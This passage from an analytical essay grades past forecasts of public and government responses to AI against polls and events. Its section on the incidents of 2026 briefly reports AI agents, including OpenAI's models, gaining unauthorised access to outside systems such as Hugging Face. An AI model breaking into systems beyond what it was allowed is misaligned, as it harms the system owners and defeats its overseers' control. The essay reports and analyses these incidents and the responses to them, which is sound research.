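The small rises are also within the poll's margin of error. Gallup gives a margin of 4 percentage points for its July sample of 1,200 adults, but that applies to answers near 50%, and the equivalent for an answer near 1% is roughly 0.8 points. A true share that stayed at 0.5% all year could easily produce these readings. The share reached 1% in August and September, after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but it had also reached 1% in December and April, before that news.

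### Widespread concern, low priority

Americans sound much more worried when pollsters ask them about AI directly. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Half of the 5,062 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

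The two kinds of question measure different things, because someone can be very concerned about ten problems but will probably name only one or two as the most important. In the Pew survey, 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, 73% about food and consumer goods, 69% about healthcare and 66% about housing. AI came well behind all four, though slightly ahead of the job market, at 48%.

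Those other problems were also growing. American concern about energy prices rose sharply after the conflict with Iran began, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation was more important to Americans in October than at any other time in its four years at the top of the list. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' main priorities a week before the November midterm elections. In such a year, people could become more worried about AI without ranking it any higher among their concerns.

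Gallup's categories may also undercount concern about AI. A person who fears that AI will take her job might answer "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment. But only 1% gave an unemployment answer in September. Even if all of them had been thinking about AI, the combined share would have been about 2%, the level that the survey's respondents expected nine months earlier.

Since 2017, Gallup has asked workers whether they worry that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share who do rose from 13% in 2017 to 27% in August 2026, with seven points of that rise coming in the final year. Among college graduates, it rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. Now 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 are worried,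 compared with 19% of older workers.

Other polls found growing concern. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's environmental effects has risen over the past year. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

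The AI Digest respondents were right that concern about AI would grow, but they greatly overestimated how many people would name AI as their top issue. Politicians may support a new rule because 64% of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, but they are unlikely to lose their seats over AI while voters care more about food and fuel.

### Scenarios and policy forecasts

Few other predictions of the social response give a number that can be checked against a regular poll. The table grades a selection of these other predictions from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, *AI 2027* and the *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich that includes predictions for the following twelve months.

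| Source and date | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Clear: right event, too late a date |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | By 2025, a patchwork of poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda | Many American states, among others, passed rules on political deepfakes | Probably right, but vague |
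| *State of AI Report*, October 2022 | An elected British, American or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Governments took up AI safety in 2023, mostly by other means | Right direction, doubtful on the wording |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2023 | Little global governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments | Companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 | Mostly right |
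| *State of AI Report*, October 2024 | Early enforcement of the EU's AI Act is softer than expected | The European Commission proposed delays in November 2025 | Right direction, slightly late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The US defence department quietly hires the leading AI company in late 2026 | It announced a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 | Fairly clear: happened earlier, and openly |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers by late 2026 | Weaker hiring of junior staff in exposed occupations | Partly right, but vague |
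| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | The period runs to the end of the year | Too early |

Two of the clearer cases concern national security, and in both the government acted earlier than predicted. The public responded more slowly than respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted. The government may have moved faster because a president can restrict exports or sign a defence contract without waiting for voters to care about AI. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the same people wrote both scenarios.

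Whether the prediction about junior engineers was right depends on what counts as turmoil. dpa-AFX reports signs of weaker hiring for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but only a modest effect on overall employment, with American unemployment steady at 4.1%. That might be turmoil to a recent computer science graduate but not to a labour economist.

The 2023 prediction about global governance still describes the period well, though a strict judge could call it wrong. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature an AI treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. But the treaty sets broad principles and leaves countries much freedom in how to apply them.

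The *State of AI Report* did well partly because it predicted that little would happen or that officials would retreat. Governments usually move slowly, so such predictions often come true, and they deserve less credit than a correct prediction of a specific new law.

### Was 2023 foreseen?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. A few days later, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England, and in December the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act.

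The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so anyone who followed EU law could expect a vote within a few years. But heads of government were surprisingly quick to take up risks from the most advanced models, including the loss of human control.

The *State of AI Report* of October 2022 came close to predicting the social response. It predicted political interest in AGI labs, but interest from one elected politician in the United Kingdom, the United States or the EU would have been enough to make the prediction correct, and far more than that followed. Three worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk were also surprised by how much attention there was after GPT-4.

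There is little evidence on how accurately people predicted the social response, because numerical forecasts of public attention from before ChatGPT are rare. The available evidence suggests that people close to the subject underestimated the response in 2023, then overestimated public concern in 2025. The later error may have come from extrapolating from the recent burst of attention, as forecasters often do after a surprise.

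The American response also didn't last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Whether a forecast looks accurate can therefore depend on when it is checked. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that the United States would impose no lasting federal duties on AI developers would have looked wrong in late 2023 and right fifteen months later.

### The incidents of 2026

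The summer of 2026 provides a better test of whether warning shots provoke a strong response. That summer, AI agents gained unauthorised access to systems outside the companies that were testing them. Many responses followed, but they differ in legal force and in how likely the incidents are to have caused them.

| Response | Kind | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development | Statement | Probably in part |
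| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Voluntary act | Almost certainly |
| Six companies signed an accord with the White House | Voluntary commitment | Probably in part |
| Illinois and California passed AI laws | Binding rules | Unclear |
| The EU postponed duties for high-risk AI | Binding rules, made looser | No |

The case that the incidents caused the response is strongest for the pauses in training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an Axios article, reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks. In September, after another incident, the company paused training of its latest models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pausing lets competitors gain ground, and no law required these pauses, so they are hard to explain without the incidents.

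The pauses were also limited. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and other developers could carry on, much as one airline might ground its own planes after a fault while others keep flying the same model.

The employees' request is weaker evidence. Many who signed had probably worried about the speed of AI development for years, and the incidents may have prompted them to speak without changing their minds. They also asked for tools to pace development, which would make a slowdown possible but wouldn't commit anyone to one.

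The accord came on 29 September, about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. Given the timing, the incidents probably contributed, partly by changing what company heads were willing to say. But President Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the accord is poor evidence that the White House had decided to control AI companies more tightly.

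The state laws are the only new restrictions on the list with legal force, and their origin is the hardest to judge. Legislators in both states normally introduce bills early in the year, and the regular session in Illinois ends in May, so work on such laws usually starts well before the summer. The incidents could still have won a few votes or persuaded a governor to sign, but the existence of a law doesn't show that they did. An amendment added after July that dealt with the kind of failure that had just occurred would be better evidence.

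The EU moved in the opposite direction. A change that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, eight months before the break-in, so the incidents can't have caused it. The EU could have reopened the question after the incidents, but the delay went ahead.

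Governments can evidently act without a warning shot. The American government's most forceful act of the year, the June directive to Anthropic, came before the break-in. The 2023 response, which included a binding presidential order, followed the release of a popular chatbot rather than a serious incident. By autumn 2026, the incidents had not led the federal government to do anything comparable.

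The warning-shot view is therefore right so far about companies and unproven about governments. Four months is a short time for governments to act. If a new law takes about three years, rules prompted by the summer of 2026 might not apply until 2029, so their absence now is weak evidence against the view. Public opinion changes faster than law, but Gallup's readings for August and September were no higher than the one for April, which is already some evidence against a sudden awakening.

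### Why these predictions are hard to score

Much of the difficulty in grading these predictions comes from vague wording. "Softer than expected" doesn't specify whose expectations count, and "poorly enforced" could describe almost any rule on the internet. A prediction that, before August 2026, the EU would postpone its requirements for high-risk AI by at least a year would have been easy to grade. It would also have been more likely to prove wrong, which is perhaps why scenario writers are rarely so specific.

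Pollsters have also repeated few measures with the same wording. Chapman University has surveyed Americans' fears twelve times, but first asked specifically about AI in April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek press report. Of the 1,221 adults who took part, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. These ranked third and seventh among all fears. The survey can't be used to tell whether either fear had grown, because there are no earlier figures.

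The lack of data also makes the forecasts worse. Epoch AI thinks respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted AI's real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. Respondents could forecast a test score by looking at a dozen earlier models, but to forecast public concern they had a poll in which technology had hardly ever risen above 1%, and they had to guess whether that would change.

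A published forecast can also change the response it predicts. Suppose a well-known researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that Congress will pass an AI safety law within two years. She publishes this figure to warn that politicians aren't taking the problem seriously. The warning alarms some of them, the chance rises to 50%, and the law passes. Her 30% looks too low, but it may have been a good estimate of the law's chances if she had said nothing.

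*AI 2027* was meant to influence policy, so it could plausibly change the outcomes it predicts. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. If officials prepare for events in the scenario that then don't happen, its authors could fairly claim to have helped, and critics could just as fairly say the forecast was wrong. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also giving a number for what they expect if nobody acts on the forecast, though nobody can check that number directly.
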